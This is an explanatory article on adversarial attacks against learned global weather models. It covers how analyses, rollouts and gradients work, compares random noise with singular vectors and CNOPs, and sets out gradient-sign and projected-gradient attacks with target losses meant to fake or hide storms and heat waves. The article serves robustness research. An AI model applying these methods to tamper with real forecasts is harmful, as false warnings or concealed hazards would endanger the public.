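# Adversarial perturbations of learned global weather models

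## How a learned weather model turns an estimate of the atmosphere into a forecast

A weather forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and carries it forward in time. Physics-based models do this by solving the equations of atmospheric motion numerically on a supercomputer. A learned weather model instead uses a neural network, trained on decades of past atmospheric states, that takes one state and outputs the next. Since about 2022, learned models have caught up with physics-based ones on many standard measures of accuracy, and several weather services now run them every day.

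An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the starting estimate, computed to push the forecast toward a chosen outcome, such as a hurricane that will not come or a mild day in place of a heat wave. Researchers know the phenomenon best from image classifiers, where a change too faint to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph. Unlike a photograph, a weather model's input is already an estimate with errors, and the model repeatedly takes its own output as new input.

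### The atmosphere as a grid of numbers

A learned model takes in the atmosphere as numbers on a grid. A grid with one point per degree of latitude and longitude has 181 rows of 360 points, or 65,160 points. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that uses 84 numbers at each point: six surface variables, including temperature, wind and sea-level pressure, and six atmospheric variables at each of 13 pressure levels. One global weather state therefore contains about 5.5 million values, and GenCast takes two successive states as input, or about 11 million values. On the finer quarter-degree grid, which has 721 by 1,440 points, the same variables come to about 87 million values per state.

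Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast on the one-degree grid, which takes less computation than a finer grid. The number of input values matters because an attacker can change each one slightly.

The variables come in different units, such as kelvins, pascals and metres per second, so software puts them on one scale by dividing each by its standard deviation in the training data before they enter the network. In these normalised units, a temperature change of 0.01 is one hundredth of temperature's standard deviation.

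### The analysis and its errors

Weather stations and balloons are concentrated over rich, populated land, aircraft take measurements along flight routes, and most satellite instruments measure radiation, from which a weather centre has to infer temperature or humidity. To estimate the state of the atmosphere at every grid point, the centre combines the latest observations with a short forecast, called the background, that it started from its previous estimate. This process is called data assimilation. Its result, the analysis, is the best available gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one time.

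The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre whose data most learned models depend on, uses a method called 4D-Var. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, 4D-Var repeatedly adjusts the starting point of the short forecast until the forecast agrees more closely with the observations in space and time, while respecting physical laws. Isaksen (2013) reported that, twice a day, 4D-Var used 11 to 13 million observations to correct 80 million model variables, and that this took as much computer power as the ten-day forecast itself. Those figures are old, but they show that there were several times more unknowns than measurements, so the observations alone could not determine the state and the background had to supply the rest.

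ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* reduces the principle to a weighted average, with weights that depend on the typical error of each input. Suppose the background gives a temperature of 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer at the same place gives 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. If the two errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the background gets four fifths and the thermometer one fifth. The analysis is then 10.4 °C, with a typical error of about 0.9 °C, which is smaller than the error of either input but not zero.

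A global analysis combines observations with a short forecast. Both contain errors, so the analysis does too, and nobody can compute its error directly because the true state of the atmosphere is unknown. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* explains that the centre estimates this error by running 51 lower-resolution assimilations with slightly altered observations and models and measuring how much the results differ. The background error, which is the error of the short forecast, can't be computed directly either. To decide how large a perturbation could be, Imgrund and colleagues estimated the background error as the difference between GenCast's one-step forecast and the analysis for the same time. This estimate is convenient, but it measures how far the forecast is from an analysis rather than from the true state of the atmosphere.

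Imgrund and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide a change within these errors if it is smaller than the expected uncertainty of the analysis. Even small changes can have large effects because the atmosphere is chaotic. Slight differences in the initial condition, the state from which a forecast starts, can lead to very different weather several days later.

Learned models use analyses both in training and at the start of every forecast. Nearly all are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which applies one fixed assimilation system to decades of past observations. Some are then trained further, or fine-tuned, on the analyses that ECMWF produces with its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) for its daily forecasts.

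### Stepping forward

A learned model covers only a short stretch of time in one go, often six or twelve hours. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input. If F stands for the network and x₀ for the initial condition, the steps are

x₁ = F(x₀), x₂ = F(x₁), …, x_N = F(x_N₋₁).

This repeated application is a rollout. Lang and Magnusson write in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the network learns during training to get from one analysis to the next. It runs on its own predictions only when forecasting. GenCast takes four steps to produce a two-day forecast and 30 to produce a fifteen-day forecast. No new observations enter during the rollout, so an error in the initial condition, accidental or deliberate, passes through every step.

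Five models recur in the research:

- FourCastNet, from Nvidia and academic partners, moves ahead in six-hour steps and uses Fourier transforms to mix information across the globe.
- Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and combines them to reach a given lead time in as few steps as possible.
- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes two states six hours apart and computes the next on a mesh of nodes that covers the globe.
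- FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, chains three networks, each tuned for one five-day stretch of a fifteen-day forecast.
- GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, draws each new state at random from a range of plausible ones by gradually refining noise.

### Single forecasts and ensembles

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the original FourCastNet are deterministic, so the same initial condition always gives the same forecast. Their developers typically trained them to minimise the mean squared error, which favours the average of the possible futures over any one of them. As Price and colleagues point out, the forecast fields therefore blur at longer lead times. A single forecast also does not indicate how reliable it is.

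An ensemble addresses that problem with a set of forecasts for the same moment, made from slightly different initial conditions or with different random draws. The standard deviation among its members, called the ensemble spread, is an estimate of the uncertainty. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 51 members. One starts from the best available state, and ECMWF perturbs the initial conditions and the model for the other 50.

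Any spread in a GraphCast ensemble has to come from the initial conditions. Price and colleagues built one by adding perturbations from ERA5's estimate of its uncertainty, found that these were not enough, and added further random ones. Even then, the ensemble was overconfident, with too little spread for the size of its errors. GenCast can produce different members from the same initial conditions because every step begins with fresh noise, though Price and colleagues perturbed its initial conditions as well. Its spread usually matched its errors closely. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FourCastNet that also takes random noise as input and computes each six-hour step in a single pass.

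People who use ensemble forecasts base their decisions on probabilities. In an example from Price and colleagues, preparing for a heat wave costs a twentieth of the loss an unprepared population would suffer, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a heat wave exceeds 5%. A 50-member ensemble passes that threshold when three members predict a heat wave. An attacker would therefore need to shift only a few members to cause a false alarm, but would need to shift nearly all the members that predict a heat wave to conceal one that most of the ensemble predicts.

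### The gradient of a forecast

The gradient of the forecast with respect to the initial condition makes the search for a harmful change practical. Trial and error would be hopeless with millions of values to choose from.

Let J be a single number computed from the forecast, such as the wind speed over a city in two days' time. The gradient of J consists of one number for each value in the initial condition, ∂J/∂xᵢ, which gives the rate at which J changes when that value alone changes. For a small perturbation with components δxᵢ, the change in the forecast quantity is approximately

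δJ ≈ Σᵢ (∂J/∂xᵢ) δxᵢ.

The sum has over five million terms for one state on GenCast's one-degree grid. If each δxᵢ has the same sign as ∂J/∂xᵢ, every term raises J, and tiny individual changes add up.

The obvious way to get the gradient is to alter one value, run the forecast again, note the difference in J, and repeat for every value, at a cost of millions of forecasts. The chain rule of calculus offers a far cheaper route. Write Mₙ for the matrix of derivatives of step n's output with respect to its input. Then

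∂J/∂x₀ = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … M_Nᵀ ∂J/∂x_N,

where ᵀ marks the transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The calculation starts at the right, with the sensitivity of J to the final forecast, and works back one step at a time to the initial condition. A single backward pass yields the whole gradient, and a program need never write out the enormous matrices in full.

Meteorologists have used this method for decades under the name of adjoint modelling. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) applied it to a cyclone that intensified explosively in February 1982, using a regional physics-based model. J was the average rotation of the air in the lower half of the atmosphere over a chosen area after 24 hours, and the adjoint was used to calculate how sensitive J was to the starting fields. The data assimilation method 4D-Var also uses an adjoint, to adjust the initial condition so that the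 forecast fits the observations. An attacker makes the same kind of adjustment to fit the forecast to a chosen target.

The adjoint of a physics-based model is usually a separate piece of software that is demanding to write, because programmers have to work out the derivative of each operation in the model and code its transpose. Compilers have long automated part of this work, and the lecture slides *adjoint models* mention one that generates adjoint code from Fortran. Even so, most adjoints of the 1990s were approximate, for instance because they left out some heating and cooling processes. Errico's own adjoint estimated the derivatives of convection by making small changes and measuring the result.

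A learned model needs no separately written adjoint. Its developers build it from operations whose derivatives the software already has, and training requires a backward pass that computes how each of the network's weights affects the error. Automatic differentiation, the technique behind that pass, applies the chain rule to the operations the program has carried out. A user can obtain the gradient with respect to the initial condition by requesting derivatives with respect to the input instead of the weights. The main constraint is memory, because the software has to keep or recompute intermediate results for every step of the rollout. Bonev and colleagues trained FourCastNet 3 through rollouts of four steps, and spread each copy of the model over as many as 16 graphics processors in the later stages. GenCast is harder to differentiate through, because each of its 12-hour steps contains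 a long chain of noise-removing operations.

The gradient is exact only for small changes. Errico judged the linear approximation useful for perturbations as large as the uncertainty in the initial condition, at least for larger weather systems in which moisture was not the main factor. Beyond that range, one has to recompute the gradient as the perturbation grows.

### Which weather services run learned models

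At least four weather services had put learned models into operation by late 2026, all of them alongside physics-based models.

ECMWF has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally since February 2025. A 51-member ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and the second version of both went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). "Operational" here means the forecasts are openly available and staff support the system around the clock.

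NOAA, the US federal agency responsible for weather forecasting, lists three operational systems. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) dates them to 17 December 2025. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. AIGFS is a version of GraphCast that NOAA fine-tuned partly on its own analyses. AIGEFS is a 31-member ensemble with perturbed initial conditions and several sets of network weights. HGEFS combines those members with 31 from the physics-based ensemble.

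Germany's weather service started its learned global model, AICON, on 2 March 2026 to complement its physics-based model, ICON (Deutscher Wetterdienst, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). Canada has chosen a hybrid system, which Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) presented on 27 May. In it, a learned model named GEML, built on GraphCast, gently steers a physics-based model toward GEML's large-scale pattern. The physics-based model works out the smaller scales, which matter for heavy rain and severe storms. A manipulated GEML forecast would presumably affect the final product mainly through the large-scale pattern.

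The models that researchers usually study differ slightly from the ones in service. ECMWF ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora experimentally until it upgraded the IFS in May 2026. Before the upgrade, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) tested its effect by starting the models from two months of the new system's analyses, as they report in *Farewell to the external AI models*. Forecasts from GraphCast, Aurora and the older AIFS got worse, while those from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed. The three models that got worse were the ones that had been fine-tuned, which makes a model more accurate but also more sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from. The test shows sensitivity to an ordinary change in input, not to an adversarial one.

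### Where the published attacks enter

The published attacks alter the gridded analysis, not the raw observations. This is easy to miss in the paper by Imgrund and colleagues, because the title mentions observations and the scenario involves a compromised satellite. In their experiments, they add the perturbation directly to two successive ERA5 states, after assimilation. They also assume that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for many systems. ECMWF, for example, publishes the weights of both AIFS versions.

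A false satellite reading would reach the grid only through the assimilation system, which would weigh it against the background and other instruments, so the result would depend on all of them. Imgrund and colleagues represent this obstacle by limiting the perturbation's size and requiring it to average zero for each variable. Those limits do not show that any set of false readings would produce the specific pattern the attack requires.

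ECMWF has a prototype, AI-DOP, that forecasts in real time from the latest 30 hours of observations without first producing an analysis, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). An attack on such a model would have to tamper with the observations, but they would reach the network without passing through 4D-Var.

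## Random errors, fastest-growing errors and adversarial perturbations

Meteorologists were perturbing initial conditions long before anyone considered attacking a forecast. They used random noise, singular vectors and, later, conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations (CNOPs) to learn how quickly errors grow and how much confidence a forecast deserves. An adversarial perturbation instead aims to produce an outcome that an attacker has chosen.

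### Four ways to perturb an initial condition

Random noise is the simplest perturbation. A program draws a random number for every value in the initial condition, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero, and adds it to that value. In normalised units, the perturbed initial condition is x₀ + σξ, where x₀ is the original, ξ holds the random draws and σ sets their size. The draws do not depend on the day's weather or the model, and neighbouring grid points receive unrelated numbers. To get more realistic patterns, *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (Bülte, Horat and colleagues, 2024) also uses the scaled difference between two past states from the same month in different years, which keeps wind, temperature and pressure roughly consistent with one another.

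A singular vector is the initial perturbation that grows most over a set time under a linear approximation of the model. If M is the product of the derivative matrices of all the forecast steps, a small perturbation δ turns into Mδ by the end of the forecast, and its growth factor is

‖Mδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

The leading singular vector maximizes this ratio and is the eigenvector of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalue. Each subsequent singular vector grows the most among perturbations orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

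The answer depends on the norm ‖·‖, the rule for combining differences in wind, temperature and pressure into a single measure of size. Meteorologists usually choose a total energy norm, which weights the squared differences using physical constants and adds them up. With the standard constants, a temperature difference of 1 K counts about as much as a wind difference of 1.9 m/s.

ECMWF adds singular vectors to the initial conditions of its physics-based ensemble so that the members separate quickly. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, cite a 2022 experiment by Selz and colleagues in which adding singular vectors made the weather predictable for about a day less.

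The linear approximation holds only for small perturbations and short forecasts. Mu, Duan and Wang (2003), in *Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation and its applications*, proposed the CNOP to remove this restriction. It is the perturbation within a size limit that changes the full nonlinear forecast most. With F_t(x₀) for the forecast at lead time t, it solves

maximise ‖F_t(x₀ + δ) − F_t(x₀)‖_A over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_B ≤ β.

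Here A is the region where the forecast should change, B is the region where the perturbation may act, and β is the size limit. Mu and colleagues found that, in a simple model of El Niño started from average climate conditions, CNOPs were more likely than singular vectors of the same size to develop into an El Niño or La Niña event. Finding a CNOP requires a long search that runs the model many times. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) computed five-day CNOPs with the learned model FuXi. They note that earlier studies of tropical cyclones mostly stopped at forecasts of less than 48 hours because the search requires so much computation.

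A CNOP search rewards any large change. If region A is a box around a forecast typhoon, it makes no difference whether the storm ends up farther north, farther south or much weaker. An attacker does care. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, write the attacker's problem as

minimise ‖F_t(x₀ + δ) − y‖² over δ,

where y is the forecast the attacker wants people to see. Other target losses can take the place of the squared difference, such as the negative wind speed over one city. The best adversarial perturbation may change the forecast as a whole rather little. To trigger a false heat warning, an attacker only has to push a temperature past a threshold, and leaving the rest of the map alone makes the change harder to notice.

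An attacker must also choose the sign of the perturbation. In the linear approximation, a singular vector and its negative grow equally fast, so an ensemble can use either. But if one strengthens a storm in the forecast, the other weakens it, so only one serves the attacker's goal.

### Why a chosen perturbation has a larger effect

A short calculation shows the advantage of choosing a perturbation over drawing it at random. A small perturbation δ changes a forecast quantity J by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all n input values xᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂J/∂xᵢ.

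Suppose first that the δᵢ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation ε. Positive and negative terms largely cancel. The typical size of the sum, meaning its standard deviation, is

ε √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) = ε‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is now the ordinary length of the gradient. Next, keep the root-mean-square size at ε but make each δᵢ proportional to gᵢ, so that δ = ε√n g/‖g‖. Every term is now positive or zero, and J changes by

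ε√n ‖g‖.

In the linear approximation, the aligned perturbation changes J more than any other perturbation of the same root-mean-square size, and its effect is √n times the typical effect of random noise. One atmospheric state on GenCast's one-degree grid has roughly 5 million values (n), so the factor is about 2,200. If random noise typically shifts the forecast wind by a negligible 0.001 m/s, an aligned perturbation of equal size shifts it by 2.2 m/s. Finer grids raise the factor. The original FourCastNet takes in 20 variables at 721 by 1,440 points, or about 21 million values, so its factor is about 4,600.

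The gradient's length, ‖g‖, cancels out of the ratio. A network that strongly smooths its input may have a small ‖g‖ and react little to random noise, but its response to an aligned perturbation of the same size is still √n times as large.

The attacker's advantage over random noise depends on how the perturbation is limited. A root-mean-square limit lets an attacker concentrate the whole change on the few values to which the forecast is most sensitive, which may make the changes to those values conspicuous. Suppose instead that no value may change by more than ε, and that J depends equally on only 1% of the 5 million values. The attacker then does best by changing each of those 50,000 values by the full ε in the helpful direction, which gives an advantage over random noise of √50,000, or about 220.

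The same gap appears in theoretical work on classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a linear classifier for which the smallest adversarial perturbation stays the same size as the number of inputs grows, while the amount of random noise the classifier can tolerate increases. With 2,500 inputs, the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation.

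### Correlated errors and nonlinear models

Real analysis errors are correlated between nearby grid points. If an analysis is too warm in one place, it is probably too warm nearby. Correlated errors cancel less than independent ones, so their typical effect on the forecast is larger and the attacker's advantage is smaller.

Suppose the errors are identical within blocks of 1,000 values, say ten by ten grid points on ten levels. If the gradient is also uniform within blocks, the 5 million values act like 5,000 independent ones, and the factor drops from about 2,200 to about 70. The factor can instead rise if the gradient changes sign within blocks, because the effects of the uniform error then partly cancel, while an attacker who can still set each value separately is unaffected.

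Requiring the perturbation to be smooth also restricts the attacker. In the linear case, an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen independent patterns gains a factor of about √m over random noise, instead of √n. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended this analysis to nonlinear classifiers. Its bounds range from the random case to the worst case as the attacker's choice of patterns widens, and they depend on how sharply the boundary between two classes curves. A weather forecast has no such boundary, so the general idea applies to forecasts but the numerical bounds do not.

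The √n figure is unreliable for larger perturbations because the models are nonlinear. As the perturbation grows, the gradient changes, and a direction that strengthened the wind at first may stop doing so. Effects can also level off, since a storm cannot strengthen without limit. The factor of 2,200 therefore applies to small perturbations. Only experiments on the models can show how far an attack within a realistic limit can shift a forecast.

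### Tests with random noise

Several groups have added random noise to learned models, mostly to build ensembles. *FourCastNet* (2022), which introduced the model of that name, describes 100-member ensembles with Gaussian noise of 0.3 normalised units on every input value. Noise this large would give a wind component with a standard deviation of 5 m/s typical errors of 1.5 m/s at every grid point, unrelated to the errors at neighbouring points. Even so, the average of the 100 forecasts was clearly more accurate than the unperturbed forecast beyond about 70 hours for one component of the near-surface wind, and beyond about 100 hours for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. It was slightly less accurate in the first 48 hours, probably because averaging removed fine detail.

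Arif and colleagues read this result as evidence that FourCastNet is insensitive to small independent random errors, but note that it does not test targeted perturbations. The claim of insensitivity needs some caution, because averaging 100 forecasts cancels much of what the noise did to each one. An accurate average therefore does not show that the individual forecasts barely changed. The FourCastNet paper notes that individual perturbed forecasts are usually less accurate than the unperturbed one.

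The best amount of noise varies greatly between models. Bülte and colleagues tried the same method on Pangu-Weather and got better ensembles with a noise factor of 0.001 than with the 0.3 used for FourCastNet. They judged by the quality of the ensemble forecast, so the result does not mean that Pangu-Weather breaks down at 0.3.

The spatial pattern of the noise also appears to matter. In *Calibration of Large Neural Weather Models*, Graubner, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2022) found that independent noise dissipated quickly in a 26-variable version of FourCastNet and left too little ensemble spread for most variables. They switched to pink noise, which is stronger at large scales, and the spread then matched the forecast errors better. They also varied the network's weights between members of the same ensemble, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the noise pattern from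 that of the weights.

In the most direct robustness test, *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) started the model from ERA5 data for 13 September 2018, shortly before Florence reached the US coast. They added independent Gaussian noise to all 73 input variables at six levels, from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation, and made 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each level. They located the storm's centre by its lowest sea-level pressure.

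Florence's predicted track stayed accurate with up to 10% noise. The average position error grew markedly at 20% and above, although the storm still moved in roughly the right direction even at 50%. The model made Florence too weak and too short-lived at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause that error.

Noise with a nonzero mean, by contrast, made the forecasts nonsensical within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suspect this happened because the normalisation no longer centres the inputs on zero when their average has shifted. The shifts were large, though, because the experiment set them as a percentage of each variable's mean rather than its standard deviation. Even the smallest, 2%, shifts sea-level pressure by roughly 20 hPa and surface temperature by roughly 6 K over the whole globe. The result shows that errors in the same direction can do far more damage than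 errors that cancel, but not how the model would respond to a small consistent error.

In a second experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues replaced the entire initial atmosphere with random numbers, drawn from four distributions and scaled to resemble ERA5's range of values. Within 84 hours the model had turned most variables into smooth, coherent fields that looked like weather, but surface pressure kept most of its initial randomness and relative humidity kept some impossible negative values.

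The model thus tends to pull an incoherent input toward the patterns it learned in training. This helps against random noise, but it could also help an attacker, because a forecast that looks like normal weather doesn't prove that the initial condition was sound.

### Very small errors and the butterfly effect

Researchers have also asked whether learned models react strongly enough to errors far smaller than random noise of 10% or 50%. High-resolution physics-based models suggest that in the real atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones. They multiply within hours in thunderstorms and areas of heavy rain, spread outward, and after about two weeks affect even the largest weather patterns. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it implies that no improvement in the initial condition could extend useful forecasts much beyond two weeks.

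Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks this behaviour and greatly underestimates the growth of tiny errors. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they extended the test to six models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, the second version of FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that combines a conventional fluid solver with a neural network. They took ECMWF's estimates of the analysis error for 26 June 2021, shrank them to a thousandth of their size and ran five forecasts with each model. For comparison, they ran the physics-based model ICON at several resolutions.

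In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew by about five orders of magnitude in the first 12 hours, so the wind differences grew roughly 300-fold. Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not show this rapid growth. In GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the differences grew faster at first, but they did not follow the areas of rain, and Selz and Craig traced them to numerical noise. Graphics processors round numbers more coarsely, and the rounding errors were larger than the perturbations being tested. On ordinary processors, the fast growth vanished in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and the differences in GraphCast shrank by a factor of about five.

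Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect mainly to the training data. If ECMWF's error estimates are right, the analyses the models learned from contain errors about a thousand times larger than the test perturbations, so the data hold no information about how such tiny errors develop. A deterministic model trained on these analyses should give nearly the same forecast when its initial conditions change so little.

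The weakness does not extend to larger errors. From about 48 hours onward, the differences grew at a similar rate in all the models, both physics-based and learned, doubling about once a day. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms ordinary forecasts, which start with much larger errors. They say it might matter in rare situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America. All their experiments started from the same date.

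Other recent work agrees in part. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), a study by Kim and colleagues suggests that GenCast underestimates error growth at very large and very small scales. Selz and Craig point out that this study examined the uncertainty of ordinary forecasts rather than tiny errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that errors in GraphCast first shrink and then grow exponentially. But it concludes that forecasts from some initial conditions stay useful for much longer than the two-week limit, and leaves open whether the improvement comes from the learned model's architecture.

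A weak response to tiny errors is only a limited obstacle to an attacker. These experiments used scaled-down samples of ordinary analysis error, which were not chosen to steer the forecast. An attacker can also use patterns thousands of kilometres across, whose growth the learned models reproduce fairly well.

In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, initial errors grew at the same early rate whether they had their full size or a thousandth of it. A nearly linear response would produce this pattern, but the constant growth rate alone does not prove that the response is nearly linear. If it is, an attack may be easier to plan, because a gradient computed at the original state remains a good guide for larger perturbations.

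### Singular vectors of Pangu-Weather

Winkler and Denhard compared random and fast-growing perturbations in the version of Pangu-Weather, a learned model, that has a 24-hour time step. Their method approximates singular vectors using only ordinary forecasts, without gradients or an adjoint. It is named after the Arnoldi iteration, a standard technique for finding the main directions of a matrix too large to write down.

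The procedure begins with a random perturbation v of unit length. The program adds it to the analysis with a set amplitude h, runs the model for 24 hours and subtracts the unperturbed forecast:

I(v) = F(x₀ + hv) − F(x₀).

This difference shows how the model changed the perturbation. The program removes its components along directions already tried, rescales what remains and uses that as the next perturbation. After a number of rounds, the program has a small matrix that describes how the model stretches or shrinks perturbations within the directions explored, and it computes approximate singular vectors from this matrix.

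Winkler and Denhard ran this once a day from December 2024 to February 2025. They perturbed temperature and wind north of 35°N, about 13 million values in all. Each run started from eight random patterns and went through 12 rounds, so the search covered 96 directions.

Random noise shrank sharply in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to regain its original size, while the singular vectors grew from the start. Their largest wind changes were in the jet streams, where winds are strong and vary sharply over short distances, and their largest temperature changes were near the ground. In a case from 15 January 2025, after 48 hours the model had filtered out most of the random noise and kept the part that could grow, which had formed patterns much like the initial singular vectors.

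Winkler and Denhard find the damping plausible because the inner layers of Pangu-Weather hold far fewer numbers than its input, so the network has to compress the atmospheric state and loses fine random detail. The long time step adds to the damping by favouring large, long-lived weather patterns.

The contrast between shrinking and growing is much smaller than a factor of 2,200 because the √n argument applies to one chosen number, such as the wind over a city, whereas Winkler and Denhard measured the size of the change in the whole forecast. In the linear approximation, the mean squared growth of random noise equals the average of the squared growth factors of all the singular vectors. Most of these vectors shrink, and the leading one has the largest growth factor.

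Because the search covered only 96 directions out of 13 million, it may well have missed patterns that grow faster. The singular vectors it found all grew at similar rates, which Winkler and Denhard think may be due to the small number of directions. The search also didn't target any particular weather, so its results show that Pangu-Weather amplifies some perturbations, but not that anyone could steer it to a chosen forecast.

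### What random tests can miss

The linear estimate also suggests that random tests can miss much larger effects. FourCastNetv2 takes in about 76 million values, so an aligned perturbation has about 8,700 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. The 10% noise that left Florence's track intact would affect a single forecast quantity about as much as an aligned perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 0.00001 standard deviations. An attacker could make the aligned perturbation ten thousand times larger and still stay at the 10% level, although the linear estimate would probably fail well below that size.

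More random runs would not come close to the aligned effect. With 5 million independent values, a random perturbation would have to fall 22 standard deviations from the mean to reach even 1% of that effect, and the probability is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. Correlated errors improve the odds, but not enough. If the noise had only 5,000 independent parts, random perturbations would often reach 1% of the aligned effect, but half of it would still be 35 standard deviations from the mean. The 30 runs at each noise level for Florence and FourCastNet's 100 ensemble members sampled typical errors. A model can handle all of those well and still be highly sensitive to a few patterns that random sampling would practically never produce.

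Random-noise tests remain a reasonable check against faults that affect many values independently. Finding a harmful pattern requires using the model's response to decide what to try next. Winkler and Denhard did this with 96 perturbed forecasts a day. A gradient gives the model's sensitivity to every input value in a single backward pass.

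## Gradient-based attacks on deterministic models

A deterministic model is the simplest kind of learned model to attack because it gives a single forecast for each initial condition. The attacker uses the gradient of a target loss to change the initial condition slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, usually many times. Researchers have attacked FourCastNet and GraphCast this way, always in the white-box setting, with full access to the weights.

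### Writing the goal as a loss

An untargeted attack tries to make the forecast wrong in any way at all. Its target loss is the negative of an error,

L(δ) = −‖F_t(x₀ + δ) − r‖²,

where F_t is again the forecast at lead time t and r is a reference, such as the weather that really occurred. Studies of classifiers often ask only that the perturbed output differ from the original one, and Arif and colleagues quote this definition. It suits a classifier, because a changed label is usually a mistake. A forecast consists of continuous numbers, and almost any perturbation changes them a little, so the size of the change is what counts.

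If r is the unperturbed forecast, the attacker is searching for a CNOP. With no perturbation, the difference in the formula is zero and so is its gradient, so the search must start from a small random perturbation.

A targeted attack minimises the squared distance between the perturbed forecast and a chosen forecast y, ‖F_t(x₀ + δ) − y‖², or a simpler loss such as the negative wind speed over a city. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) also describes semi-targeted attacks, which push the forecast into a range, such as any temperature above a heat-warning threshold, instead of to an exact value.

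In a localised attack, y differs from the original forecast only inside a target area S. The loss then has two parts:

L(δ) = Σ_{i in S} (F_t(x₀ + δ)ᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σ_{i outside S} (F_t(x₀ + δ)ᵢ − F_t(x₀)ᵢ)².

The first sum pulls the forecast toward the attacker's values inside S, and the second penalises side effects everywhere else.

Papers also use "localised" for attacks that confine the perturbation itself to one region. Weather systems still carry its effect elsewhere as the forecast proceeds. Conversely, small changes spread over half the globe can combine to alter the forecast for one city.

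### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest way to turn a gradient into a perturbation. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced it for image classifiers in 2014. It changes every input value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

δ = −ε sign(∇L).

If the loss responds linearly to the perturbation and no input value may change by more than ε, the loss falls most when each value moves by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient component. The loss then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

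A toy forecast with three inputs shows how the method works and where it fails. Let a, b and c be the changes to the inputs in normalised units, none larger than 0.5, and let the forecast wind speed in metres per second be

J = 20 + 4a − 2b + c − 12ac.

The attacker wants more wind, so L = −J. At the start, the gradient of J is (4, −2, 1). The sign method therefore raises a and c and lowers b, each by the full 0.5. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 m/s, which would give a forecast of 23.5 m/s. The true result is only 20.5 m/s, because the product term, which had no effect on the gradient at the start, now subtracts 3 m/s.

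Projected gradient descent avoids this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the perturbation outside its budget, the program projects it back to the nearest point inside. Projecting means clipping any value that is too large if the budget limits each value, or shrinking the whole perturbation by a common factor if the budget limits the root mean square.

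With a step size of 0.1, the toy attack runs as follows:

| Step | a | b | c | J (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 20.58 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 21.20 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 22.06 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 23.16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 24.50 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 25.00 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 25.50 |

After the first step, the derivative with respect to c is 1 − 12 × 0.1 = −0.2, so the search begins to lower c. From step 6 onward, clipping holds a and b at their limits while c continues to fall. The final wind speed, 25.5 m/s, is the highest possible within the budget. With a real model, the search isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, because it may settle on a perturbation that no small step improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

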